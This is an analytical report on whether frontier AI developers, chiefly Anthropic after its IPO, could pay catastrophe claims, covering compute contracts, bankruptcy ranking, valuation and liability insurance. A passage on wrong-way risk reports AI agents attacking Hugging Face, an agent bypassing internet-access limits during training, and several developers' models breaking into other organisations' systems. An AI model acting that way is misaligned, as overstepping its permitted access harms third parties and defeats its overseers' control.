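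Anthropic put these commitments at $895.4 billion on 2 November and at $900.9 billion eight days later. Substantially all of the money is for computing and infrastructure. In the later filing, $70.7 billion is due in the year to 30 September 2027, up from $69.8 billion in the earlier one. About $447.5 billion is due before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* in The Standard.

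Even this total leaves out a further $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to spend on Google's chips and more than $20 billion it expects to spend with the chipmaker AMD. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) explains that these amounts are left out because the contracts have no fixed price. Including them would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

How much of this could become a claim in bankruptcy depends on whether Anthropic can cancel the contracts. The table draws on a comparison of contract terms in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), with Google's amount updated from the amended filing.

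| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2bn in rent, before interest | No, except on a default |
| Google | $121.3bn | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceX's AI division | Up to $120.5bn | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110bn | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
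| Nscale | Up to $44.6bn | In limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | About $41.3bn | Most of it, if Lambda fails to secure its building in time |

The SpaceX contract looks as large as Google's but poses far less risk to other creditors, because once the initial periods end, Anthropic could leave by paying for roughly three more months. At the full-delivery rate of about $3.1 billion a month, that would come to about $9 billion. Most of the other large contracts are harder to leave. About 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion was either impossible to cancel or payable regardless of use, according to a Reuters report summarised in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

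### Who owns the chips

Anthropic rents many of the chips it uses, so its creditors can't sell them. For the chips it gets through Broadcom, investors have set up special-purpose vehicles, which are companies created for a single transaction. Each vehicle borrows money to buy chips, leases them to Anthropic and repays its lenders from the rent.

The first of these deals, Big Sky, raised about $35 billion. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of that, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which pieced the deal together from other companies' filings. About $4.4 billion is junior debt, which the vehicle repays only after its senior debt and whose holders depend on Anthropic to keep paying. A second deal, Project North Star, provides $63 billion. CoinGape's *Blackstone Warns Anthropic Could Receive High Junk Credit Rating Following IPO* reports that Broadcom guarantees more than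 $42 billion of senior loans and that Anthropic's lease payments support $18 billion of junior debt.

Suppose such a vehicle owes $40 billion to senior lenders and $15 billion to junior ones when Anthropic stops paying rent. The vehicle takes back the chips and sells them for $25 billion, which goes to the senior lenders. Broadcom pays the remaining $15 billion owed to them. The junior lenders have received nothing, and their best chance of repayment is the vehicle's claim against Anthropic for unpaid rent.

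Broadcom's guarantee protects the lenders but doesn't pay people harmed by Anthropic. It may not reduce the claims against Anthropic either, because a guarantor that pays a debt can often take over the lender's right to collect it. An assessor needs the lease and the guarantee to find out how much the vehicle could claim from Anthropic and whether Broadcom could claim as well.

Hindustan Times (2026) reports that Anthropic has recently begun to buy hardware directly. Its creditors could sell that equipment, unless a lender already has a security interest in it. But chips lose value as newer ones appear, so the purchase price is a poor guide to their resale value.

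### Which company owes the claim

A large business usually consists of a parent company and many subsidiaries, and its published accounts combine their finances. Claimants can normally collect only from the companies that caused the harm or agreed to pay for it. Suppose the parent holds $80 billion in cash and a subsidiary that runs the AI model holds $20 billion. The accounts would show $100 billion, but people harmed by the subsidiary could normally reach only $20 billion. They could also reach the parent's money if the parent guaranteed the subsidiary's debts, or if its own carelessness contributed to the harm, for example because its managers ordered the model's release.

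If the parent ran the model, the victims can reach the $80 billion and the parent's shares in the subsidiary. Those shares are worth only what remains after the subsidiary has paid its creditors. Lenders often avoid this problem by asking every important company in a group to guarantee a loan. Anthropic's credit line includes guarantees, and an assessor should find out which companies gave them.

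Anthropic, PBC sold the shares to the public. To locate the money reported in its group accounts, an assessor would need a list of its subsidiaries, the cash each holds, and the names of the companies that sign customer contracts, employ the researchers and run the models.

### How a bankruptcy court would divide the money

In a US bankruptcy, secured creditors are paid first, up to the value of the assets pledged to them. The costs of the bankruptcy and a few privileged debts, such as some recent wages and taxes, are paid next. Unsecured creditors, including suppliers, most bondholders and people harmed by the company's products, then share what is left in proportion to their claims. Shareholders receive money only if all creditors have been paid in full.

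The technology companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares would therefore be paid last as shareholders. Those that also supply computing would rank equally with the victims for any money owed under their supply contracts. Victims get no priority for having been hurt, and unlike a bank, they could not ask for security before the accident.

Suppose a developer enters bankruptcy with $100 billion of liquid assets. It has drawn and spent a secured credit line of $15 billion. Suppliers claim $400 billion for broken computing contracts, which is a little less than half of Anthropic's commitments, and accident victims are owed $50 billion. Ignoring legal costs and privileged debts, the calculation takes three steps:

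1. The banks take $15 billion, which leaves $85 billion.
2. The unsecured claims add up to $400 billion + $50 billion = $450 billion.
3. Each unsecured creditor receives 85 ÷ 450, or about 19 cents per dollar owed.

Victims receive about $9.4 billion of the $50 billion they are owed, and suppliers receive $75.6 billion. Without the suppliers' claims, the same company could have paid the victims in full and had $35 billion left over.

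In symbols, if L is the company's liquid assets, S its secured debt, C the suppliers' claims and V the victims' claims, then the victims receive

V × (L − S) ÷ (C + V)

as long as there is too little money to pay everyone. The formula leaves out insurance and anything the company's models, brand or equipment might fetch.

### What would change the victims' share

The suppliers' claims would probably be smaller than the prices in their contracts. When a customer breaks a contract, the supplier generally has to take reasonable steps to limit its losses, for instance by renting the capacity to someone else. If the suppliers recovered three-quarters of the $400 billion that way, their claims would fall to $100 billion and the victims would receive $28.3 billion.

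Suppliers might find it hard to rent their AI chips to other customers after an AI catastrophe. If governments stopped other developers from training large models, chip rents could collapse, and the suppliers' losses would stay close to the full contract price. Suppliers may also argue that they have no duty to limit their losses where a contract requires a minimum payment regardless of use. Some US courts have accepted this argument for natural gas contracts that required buyers to take the gas or pay for it anyway.

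US bankruptcy law also limits landlords' claims for future rent on buildings and land to one year's rent or 15% of the remaining lease, whichever is greater, and never more than three years' rent. Suppose $100 billion of the suppliers' claims came from data-centre leases with 20 years left at $5 billion a year. The landlords could claim only three years' rent, or $15 billion, and the victims' share of the money would rise to $11.6 billion.

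The limit does not apply to equipment leases, so it would not reduce Broadcom's $161.2 billion. It might apply to a 20-year lease at a Kentucky data-centre campus that capefearadvisors found in TeraWulf's filings. An assessor would have to read each contract to tell whether it leases a building or sells a computing service. Courts may also reduce claims for payments due far in the future, because that money is worth less today. At a discount rate of 8%, a payment of $10 billion due in 15 years is worth about $3.2 billion.

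The table shows how much the victims would receive under different assumptions. Each row changes only one part of the original example.

| Change to the example | Money left after secured debt | Unsecured claims | Recovery rate | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $85bn | $450bn | 19% | $9.4bn |
| Suppliers recover three-quarters of their losses elsewhere | $85bn | $150bn | 57% | $28.3bn |
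| Legal limit applies to $100bn of building leases | $85bn | $365bn | 23% | $11.6bn |
| Company has borrowed and spent another $50bn of secured debt | $35bn | $450bn | 8% | $3.9bn |
| Company has $250bn of liquid assets | $235bn | $450bn | 52% | $26.1bn |

Anthropic's position just after the share sale was close to the one in the last row, but the company raised that money to spend it. A company in trouble may also offer its remaining assets as security for new loans, as in the fourth row. An assessor should therefore repeat the calculation using the cash and secured debt the company is likely to have a year or two later.

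A developer might also keep operating during bankruptcy. Chapter 11 lets a company keep the contracts it needs and drop the others. It must honour the contracts it keeps, so those suppliers would not be among the creditors waiting for payment, but the company would need cash to pay them. If the business recovered, victims might receive more than in a liquidation, perhaps partly in shares. PG&E funded about half of its wildfire victims' trust with its own shares, so the victims' compensation depended on its share price.

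### How the other developers compare

OpenAI reportedly has no debt and about $665 billion of purchase commitments. It has not published accounts like Anthropic's, so these figures are less reliable. The report of zero debt needs the same checks for convertible notes and borrowing by other companies. According to NDTV Profit, chipmakers have guaranteed billions of dollars in loans to companies that rent hardware to OpenAI and Anthropic.

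An assessor who doesn't know OpenAI's cash balance can still estimate what share of it victims might receive. If half of OpenAI's commitments became claims in bankruptcy and victims were owed $50 billion, the victims would hold about 13% of the unsecured claims and receive about 13 cents of each dollar left after secured debts were paid. OpenAI's controlling nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, also owns part of the company, but as a shareholder it would not normally have to pay the company's debts.

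SpaceX has a rocket and satellite business as well as its AI division. It raised $75 billion when it listed in June, or $86 billion by another count that probably includes extra shares sold to the underwriters. It then sold $25 billion of bonds. If those bonds are unsecured, their holders would share any shortfall with accident victims. People harmed by the AI division would also have to establish whether it is a separate subsidiary, because if it is, they might not be able to reach the money from rockets and satellites.

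SpaceX's finances also depend partly on Anthropic's. At full delivery, Anthropic's contract would bring SpaceX about $37 billion a year. An accident that bankrupted Anthropic could end that income and leave SpaceX among the unsecured creditors. An assessor should therefore consider whether one developer's failure would weaken another's finances.

Google is Anthropic's supplier, shareholder and possible lender, so it would lose money if Anthropic failed. But it had more cash than Anthropic at the end of June, and its advertising business earns large profits that don't depend on Anthropic. Google LLC, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs both the search engine and the Gemini models, so someone with a claim against it could probably reach the advertising money without suing Alphabet.

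Meta Platforms, the group's listed parent, runs the social networks and develops AI, so a claim against it could also reach advertising income. But Meta too has placed some of its infrastructure in separate companies. In 2025 it announced a $27 billion joint venture for a data centre in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the venture. Meta rents the site and has promised the venture a capped payment if it leaves early and the property has lost value. Meta's creditors could reach only its 20% share of the venture. Any payment Meta owed under the promise would add to the claims against it.

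## Judging value that rests on unreleased models

Anthropic's offering price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). That is about six times the cash and short-term investments it held after the sale. Most of the $1.5 trillion is what investors will pay today for profits they hope Anthropic will earn years from now, and many of those profits would have to come from models it has not released. The valuation therefore does not show that Anthropic could pay a $1 trillion claim.

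### Turning market value into cash

Market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. When the price rises, the shareholders get richer, but the company's bank balance stays the same. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who run Anthropic, each sold shares worth over $280 million in November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. That money went to them, not to Anthropic.

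The share price also comes from trades in a small fraction of the company's shares. Investors traded almost 380 million Anthropic shares on 30 November, a busy day, according to the German market report *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). That was about 2% of the total, and the owners of the other 98% could not all have sold at the same price.

A company that needs cash can sell new shares, borrow, or sell some of what it owns. Suppose an accident leaves a developer owing $200 billion. It has $100 billion in cash, and investors think its business is now worth $150 billion. If new investors put in the missing $100 billion, the company can pay the claim and still has a business worth $150 billion. The investors would want two-thirds of the company in return, which is harsh on the old shareholders but possible. If the business is worth only $80 billion, the investors would be paying $100 billion for something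 worth $80 billion even if they got all of it, so they refuse. Selling shares can therefore cover the whole claim only if

B > H − L

where B is what the business is worth after the accident, H is the claim and L is the developer's liquid assets. The share price on the day before the accident does not appear in this condition.

Borrowing depends on the same post-accident value. NDTV Profit reports that even before any accident, bond-fund managers expected Anthropic's bonds to be rated in the BB category, below investment grade. That would limit Anthropic mainly to the US junk-bond market, worth about $1.7 trillion, compared with $8.6 trillion for investment-grade corporate bonds. A $100 billion loan would be about 6% of the junk-bond market. thezvi puts the yield on Anthropic's junior debt at around 8.5%, at which the loan would cost $8.5 billion a year in interest. After an accident, lenders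 would charge a higher rate, if they lent at all.

BP helped pay for the Deepwater Horizon spill by selling more than $30 billion of oil fields and other assets. Buyers wanted them because a spill in the Gulf of Mexico did not reduce the amount of oil elsewhere. But an AI developer's most valuable assets are its models, and an accident with one model can make buyers doubt the others.

### Splitting the valuation

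An assessor can split a valuation V into liquid assets L, the value of products already on sale C, and a remainder G that rests on growth:

G = V − L − C

To estimate C, take the current annual revenue R, assume that a share m of it is profit, and assume that this profit continues unchanged forever. At a discount rate r of 10%, an investor would pay $100 today for $10 a year forever. In general:

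C = R × m ÷ r

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. At an assumed profit margin of 30%, that yields $20.4 billion in annual profit, which is worth about $204 billion without growth at a 10% discount rate. Subtracting this and about $200 billion of liquid assets from the $1.5 trillion valuation leaves roughly $1.1 trillion, or 73%, for growth. The figure for liquid assets is lower than the $249 billion estimated for 20 November because Anthropic raised the money to spend it. Counting all of it would reduce the remainder to $1.05 trillion.

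The margin is the most debatable assumption. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter, and thezvi cites an adjusted operating margin of 11%. A higher margin is defensible here because a company that sold only its existing models could stop paying to develop new ones. But its sales would shrink as rivals released better models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If the profit from existing models falls by a fraction d each year, the formula becomes C = R × m ÷ (r + d).

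The first row of the table shows the original calculation. Each of the others changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Current products | Left for growth | Share of $1.5tn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin 30%, discount rate 10%, constant profit | $204bn | $1.10tn | 73% |
| Margin 11% | $75bn | $1.23tn | 82% |
| Margin 50% | $340bn | $0.96tn | 64% |
| Discount rate 8% | $255bn | $1.05tn | 70% |
| Discount rate 15% | $136bn | $1.16tn | 78% |
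| Profit halves every year | $34bn | $1.27tn | 84% |
| Profit grows 5% a year forever | $408bn | $0.89tn | 59% |

Growth makes up more than half of the valuation in every row. Profits from today's products would have to grow by about 8.4% a year forever to account for all of the valuation except the liquid assets. No company could sustain that, because it is faster than the world economy grows.

The $1.1 trillion is an upper limit on what depends on unreleased models, because growth can also come from customers finding more uses for existing models, Anthropic selling those models in more countries, or cheaper chips raising its margin. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as before. Some of that increase would probably have happened without new models, but Anthropic released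 several during the year, and outsiders can't separate the two effects. If existing models lose their value quickly, the limit rises towards $1.3 trillion, which is everything except the liquid assets.

Anthropic told investors that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced models, and that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", Financial Express reports. thezvi reads the filing as a plan based on recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI), without which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals. An assessor who attributed two-thirds of the growth to unreleased models would be attributing about $730 billion, almost half of the offering valuation, to products that no customer has bought yet.

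The same method would probably leave a smaller share for unreleased models at Google and Meta, since their advertising businesses already earn large profits. For OpenAI, which has not listed its shares, V comes from private funding rounds. Investors in these rounds often receive extra rights, such as getting their money back before other shareholders, so multiplying the price they paid per share by the total number of shares can overstate the company's value.

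### Why the accounts show almost nothing

A balance sheet does not help much in checking these estimates. Under US accounting rules, companies generally record research and development as an expense when they incur the cost. If a developer spends $10 billion on training a model, its cash falls by that amount and no new asset appears, however good or bad the model is. The balance sheet does include any chips the developer bought, because it can use them for other work, but it leaves out the model's weights, which are the numbers that the model learns during training and that determine how it behaves.

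US rules make an exception for some software costs, which a company can record as an asset once the project has advanced far enough. Deciding when a model has reached that point takes judgement. Revised rules for software that a company uses internally or offers as an online service become mandatory for financial years beginning after 15 December 2027. Under these rules, companies must wait to record costs as an asset while significant uncertainty remains, for instance because important features are new or unproven. Most frontier models in training involve this kind of uncertainty.

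The international standard on intangible assets, IAS 38, also treats research as an expense. Development costs become an asset only if the company can show, among other things, that it can finish the product, that the product will probably bring in money, and that it can measure the costs reliably. Even then, the company initially records what it spent on the model, not what the model might earn.

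When one company buys another, however, the buyer has to estimate the value of unfinished technology and record it in its own accounts. The same weights could therefore appear at zero in the developer's books and at $50 billion in the buyer's, so a low figure is not evidence that an unreleased model is worthless. To judge the model's value, an assessor would need the developer's revenue forecasts and training schedule, and preferably the results of tests by outsiders.

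### What model weights might fetch

If a developer fails, its creditors may try to sell its weights, including those of unreleased models, but they would have to do so quickly. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. The price of processing text with AI has also fallen by 97% since the end of 2024, according to data from the investment research firm Morningstar. A Morningstar analyst argues that total spending on AI can keep growing despite such cuts because people use it more. Such growth does little for the owner of an old model, although it helps developers with new models to sell.

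Suppose a new model could at first earn its buyer $20 billion a year in profit, with that rate halving every six months. Over its life, the model would earn about $14 billion. If a bankruptcy court took nine months to approve the sale, the remaining profits would be about $5 billion, and a buyer would pay less than that.

Buyers also want to be the only ones who have the weights. Weights are computer files, so a thief can copy them without taking the originals. According to CBS News, Anthropic has warned investors that foreign governments or its own staff might steal information about its models, and that spies might apply for jobs under false identities. Theft could also cause the accident. If criminals stole a model and used it to shut down hospitals, copies might already be circulating when the hospitals tried to collect damages.

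Legal restrictions would reduce the number of possible buyers. Rival developers and cloud companies have the chips and staff to use the weights, but competition authorities might object to such a sale. The US government can block foreign buyers on national security grounds and could limit exports of weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. Regulators can also require a company to delete a model. The photo app company Everalbum agreed in a 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission to delete models it had built with its users' photos.

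A model that has just caused a catastrophe would be even harder to sell, because the buyer could be liable for any further harm. Selling the whole company, with its staff, customers and computing contracts, would probably raise more than selling the model's weights alone. An assessor applying a strict test of whether victims would get paid should value unreleased weights at zero.

### When the accident also delays the product

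Wrong-way risk is the risk that whatever creates a debt will also reduce the debtor's ability to pay it. An insurer that covers houses in one town and invests in property there faces this risk, because a flood would both bring in claims and lower the value of its investments.

An average can hide the problem completely. Suppose a developer has $100 billion in cash and could normally raise another $200 billion from investors. There is a 1% chance of an accident that costs $200 billion, after which investors would supply only $20 billion. Averaged over both outcomes, the developer has access to

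0.99 × $300 billion + 0.01 × $120 billion ≈ $298 billion

If the accident happens, the developer has $120 billion and $80 billion of the victims' losses go unpaid, even though the developer appeared to have more than enough beforehand. An assessor should therefore estimate what the developer could raise given that the accident has happened.

OpenAI had a small-scale version of this problem in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). The attack gave Hugging Face a possible claim against OpenAI and delayed work on products that might have earned the money to pay it. In September, an agent got around limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models,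 the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

Later that month OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI wanted to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had already paid to develop the model and had to wait for any income from it. According to *Anthropic Aktie*, the Wall Street Journal reported in December that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets. An assessor would want to know how much of the shortfall came from delayed models.

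Suspending a model that customers already use does damage sooner. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was suspended in 2026. Anthropic earned about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter, so losing a model that brought in a third of that would cost about $1.9 billion a month. Customers pay mostly for what they use, but much of Anthropic's computing bill is fixed, and the company has warned that slower growth could strain its liquidity and lead to defaults, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

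An accident with a released model can also delay the next one. Anthropic uses its models to help build their successors and told investors that flaws could pass from one model to the next and be hard to detect or repair, CBS News reports. After an accident, a developer might therefore have to examine or retrain an unreleased model before anyone would trust it.

Delay alone is costly when so much of the value lies in the future. If an accident postponed all of Anthropic's $1.1 trillion of growth by a year, the present value of that growth would fall to $1 trillion at a 10% discount rate. If rivals also took a third of the growth during the delay, about $670 billion would be left. Rivals could plausibly do so because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to an essay by Dario Amodei described in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model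 over safety concerns*.

A developer may even lose value because of another developer's accident. Anthropic warned in its filing that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The investors it might turn to for help, such as Google and Amazon, could lose money at the same time.

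### Investors have kept paying after incidents

Recent fundraising is evidence against a strong form of wrong-way risk. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU. Investors still bought Anthropic's shares on a record scale in November. Google and Meta were also seeking new money for data centres around the time Anthropic published its prospectus, Yeni Şafak reports.

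These cases show that a developer can still raise money after a safety incident. But the break-ins had created only small known claims, so investors had little reason to fear that their money would go to victims. They were also paying for growth. Investors who fund computing capacity can expect a share of the profits it produces, but compensating victims produces no new profits.

BP is a better guide to how a company might pay large claims. It lost more than half of its market value in about ten weeks after the 2010 spill and still paid, largely because its other oil fields kept producing. Google or Meta might be able to pay large claims from advertising income. Anthropic would have more trouble, since nearly all of its revenue comes from AI.

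Anthropic's shares also rose when it delayed a model. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would start training its next model at least six weeks late to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as people intend). The shares rose by about 7% at the opening, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), and by 15.9% over the day. Investors had other reasons to buy, though. *Anthropic Aktie* lists a bullish analyst's forecast and the company's addition to widely used MSCI share indexes, which obliges some funds to buy its shares. Amodei also said that no security or safety incident had prompted the delay, so the delay created no claims against the company. The rise is therefore weak evidence of how investors would react to a delay that followed a catastrophe.

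### Anthropic's first weeks of trading

Anthropic's valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion by the time it published its prospectus, Yeni Şafak reports. The valuation changed faster after the listing. The table uses share prices from CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) and *Anthropic Aktie*. It scales the $1.5 trillion valuation in proportion to each price, then subtracts the same $404 billion for liquid assets and current products.

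| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of the company | Left for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offering | $83.00 | $1.50tn | $1.10tn |
| 19 November, high | $115.10 | $2.08tn | $1.68tn |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.76tn | $1.35tn |
| 25 November, low | $73.85 | $1.33tn | $0.93tn |
| 27 November, close | $91.88 | $1.66tn | $1.26tn |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $1.92tn | $1.52tn |
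| 4 December, close | $126.00 | $2.28tn | $1.87tn |

The part of Anthropic's value attributed to growth doubled in the nine days to 4 December, though its cash and current products cannot have changed nearly as much. The company's value rose by $940 billion, more than four times the $200 billion claim used to test a developer's finances.

News reports can make these movements look smaller because they differ in which shares they count. On 20 November the company was worth about $1.6 trillion including shares that employees, lenders and others may later receive, or $1.2 trillion counting only existing shares, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). CNA's figure of $1.63 trillion for 3 December appears to count only existing shares. Comparing it with the $1.5 trillion at the offering gives a rise of 9%, although the share price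 had risen by 47%.

Some of the swings had little to do with Anthropic's prospects. The early fall came during a wider sell-off in technology shares. Index funds, which buy regardless of the company's prospects, may buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year, according to an estimate in The Korea Times. Insiders can sell more of their shares after each earnings announcement, which could push the price down again.

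The share price can even rise because a model looks dangerous. On 30 November Anthropic published research in which AI made progress on the mathematics behind modern encryption. The US National Security Agency then urged organisations to move faster to stronger methods, and on 3 December the shares rose another 8.3%. *Anthropic Aktie* explains that investors had come to see the company as a symbol of what AI could do. A model that can help break encryption may earn more, but it could also lead to larger claims, so an assessor should not treat a higher share price as a sign that victims are better protected. A safer estimate of what Anthropic could raise from investors after an accident would start with the business it would still have, and count growth from unreleased models only where an investor has made a binding promise to supply money even then.

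## Finding out what insurance would pay

An insurance policy is a binding promise to pay after an accident, and the victims usually don't have to share the money with the developer's other creditors. In the earlier bankruptcy example, where creditors received 19 cents per dollar, an extra $1 billion in cash would have brought the victims about $110 million more, compared with about $830 million more from a $1 billion liability policy that covered the accident. But an assessor has to read a policy to know whether it would cover an accident, and developers rarely publish theirs.

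In a US federal lawsuit, the defendant must show the plaintiff any insurance policy that might pay the judgment. Lenders and large customers can ask for policies before they sign a contract. They should ask for the full text with all endorsements (amendments that add or remove cover), since a one-page certificate usually leaves out most of the exclusions.

### The policies a developer may hold

The table draws on Trout and on Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026).

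| Policy | What it might pay for | Main gap for AI harm |
|---|---|---|
| Technology errors and omissions (E&O) | Losses when an agent gives wrong information, writes faulty code or makes an unauthorised payment; sometimes copyright claims | Often excludes injury and property damage |
| Commercial general liability | Injury or property damage, for instance from a robot that runs on the developer's model; also defamation | New exclusions for generative AI; little cover for purely financial losses |
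| Cyber | Data breaches, and occasionally a security hole that the developer's agent created elsewhere | Mostly limited to breaches of the developer's own systems |
| Directors' and officers' (D&O) | Suits accusing the company's leaders of wrongful acts, often from shareholders | Doesn't pay people harmed by the AI |

Few of these policies mention AI. That can help the developer, because courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour. Trout found in 2025 that insurance brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as those from false statements and copyright violations.

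Insurance is less likely to cover catastrophes. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. If a foreign government used a stolen model to shut down a power grid, the exclusions for war-like acts and infrastructure failure could both apply. State law can also limit what insurers pay. California does not let them pay punitive damages, so the developer would have to pay any such award there itself.

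### What to read in a policy

An assessor needs at least six facts from each policy:

- Which companies it insures. If the policy names the parent but not the subsidiary that runs the model, the insurer may owe nothing for the subsidiary's accident.
- The limits per claim and in total. In an example from Trout, a data breach affects 100,000 customers, who file 50 lawsuits. With a limit of $5 million per claim, the insurer pays at most $5 million for the breach, not $5 million per lawsuit. The total limit, also called the aggregate limit, caps what the insurer pays for all claims in the policy period.
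- The retention, which is the amount the developer pays before the insurer pays anything. Some policies require the developer to have actually paid it, which a bankrupt company may be unable to do.
- The exclusions, including those in endorsements.
- The sums the insurer has already paid, because they reduce what is left of the total limit. Legal defence costs often count towards the limit too.
- The renewal date, after which the insurer can change the terms or refuse to continue.

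The renewal date matters most for E&O and D&O policies, which are usually claims-made, meaning that the insurer covers claims made during the policy period even if the mistake happened earlier. Suppose a developer releases a flawed model in 2026 and the victims sue in 2029. The 2026 policy pays nothing, and the developer is covered only if it has a 2029 policy that doesn't exclude the claim. Some policies also exclude conduct before a set retroactive date. Insurers may well add exclusions after a serious accident, just as the lawsuits begin. A developer can sometimes protect itself by formally notifying its current insurer of the accident before anyone sues.

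General liability policies more often work on an occurrence basis, so the policy in force when the injury happened pays, however late the claim arrives. An assessor may therefore need to see policies that expired years ago.

Mergers can also leave gaps, because one policy typically covers the acquired company's conduct before the merger and another covers its conduct afterwards. David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, told Help Net Security that a claim about conduct in both periods may fall under neither policy. A suit over a model that xAI built before SpaceX bought it, and kept selling afterwards, could raise this problem.

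A developer can also lose cover because of what it told the insurer. Insurers now ask for test results and rules on human oversight, and they may treat the answers as warranties and refuse to pay if they are false. A developer that promised to test its models but skipped the tests could therefore be both negligent and uninsured.

### How $1 billion of cover can pay $40 million

Suppose a developer reports $1 billion of insurance, made up of $400 million of general liability cover, $300 million of technology errors and omissions (E&O) cover, $200 million of cyber cover and $100 million of directors and officers (D&O) cover. One of its AI agents then erases records at 400 clinics, and each clinic sues for $5 million, for a total of $2 billion.

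The general liability policy excludes generative AI, the cyber policy covers only the developer's own systems, and the D&O policy covers only suits against the developer's leaders. That leaves the E&O policy, which has a limit of $100 million per claim and a retention of $25 million. It treats all lawsuits over the same error as one claim. The insurer has already paid $240 million during the year, so only $60 million of the policy's $300 million total remains. Legal defence takes $20 million of that, and the clinics receive the other $40 million, which is 4% of the reported insurance and 2% of what they are owed.

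In symbols, let H be the covered claim, R the retention, Q the limit per claim, T the total limit, U the amount already used and D the defence costs that count towards the limit. The victims receive

min(H − R, Q, T − U) − D

or nothing if the result is negative. In the example, in millions of dollars, this is min(1,975, 100, 60) − 20 = 40.

Treating the lawsuits as separate claims would not help the clinics, because each $5 million suit would fall below the $25 million retention and the insurer would pay nothing.

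### AI exclusions since 2025

Insurers have begun to remove AI from ordinary policies. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked US state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard liability cover, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. WR Berkley's wording would exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy language for most US commercial insurers, published two main exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury and for harms such as defamation, while the other keeps the cover for bodily injury.

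Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google for more than $110 million because Google's AI search summaries falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued Wolf River. A general liability policy might cover this as defamation, but if the policy had either exclusion, Google would probably have to pay any damages itself.

By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to a review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The count doesn't show how many policies contain these exclusions, and AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its own. Bloomberg Law says the rollout has been limited so far and that policyholders should worry more about older exclusions, such as those for cyber incidents, intellectual property or professional services,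 which insurers can also apply to AI claims.

Small differences in an exclusion's wording can decide whether an insurer has to pay. Some exclusions apply to claims "for" a particular kind of loss, while others apply to any claim "arising out of" AI output. Suppose a factory burns down after its staff followed a chatbot's maintenance advice. The insurer could more easily refuse the claim under the "arising out of" wording, because the chatbot's advice led to the fire.

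Anthropic may have another gap in its insurance coverage. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's S-1 discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses with no upper limit. Many liability policies exclude liability that a company takes on by contract, so Anthropic might have to pay large indemnities from its own funds.

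### What is known about developers' cover

OpenAI is the only developer with a widely reported figure. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with help from the insurance broker Aon. Semafor notes that the report contained conflicting figures, so $300 million is better treated as an upper estimate. That amount would pay a fifth of a claim the size of Anthropic's settlement with authors, and 1.5% of a $20 billion claim. There seems to be no newer figure, and the many lawsuits since then may have changed the amount and terms of the cover.

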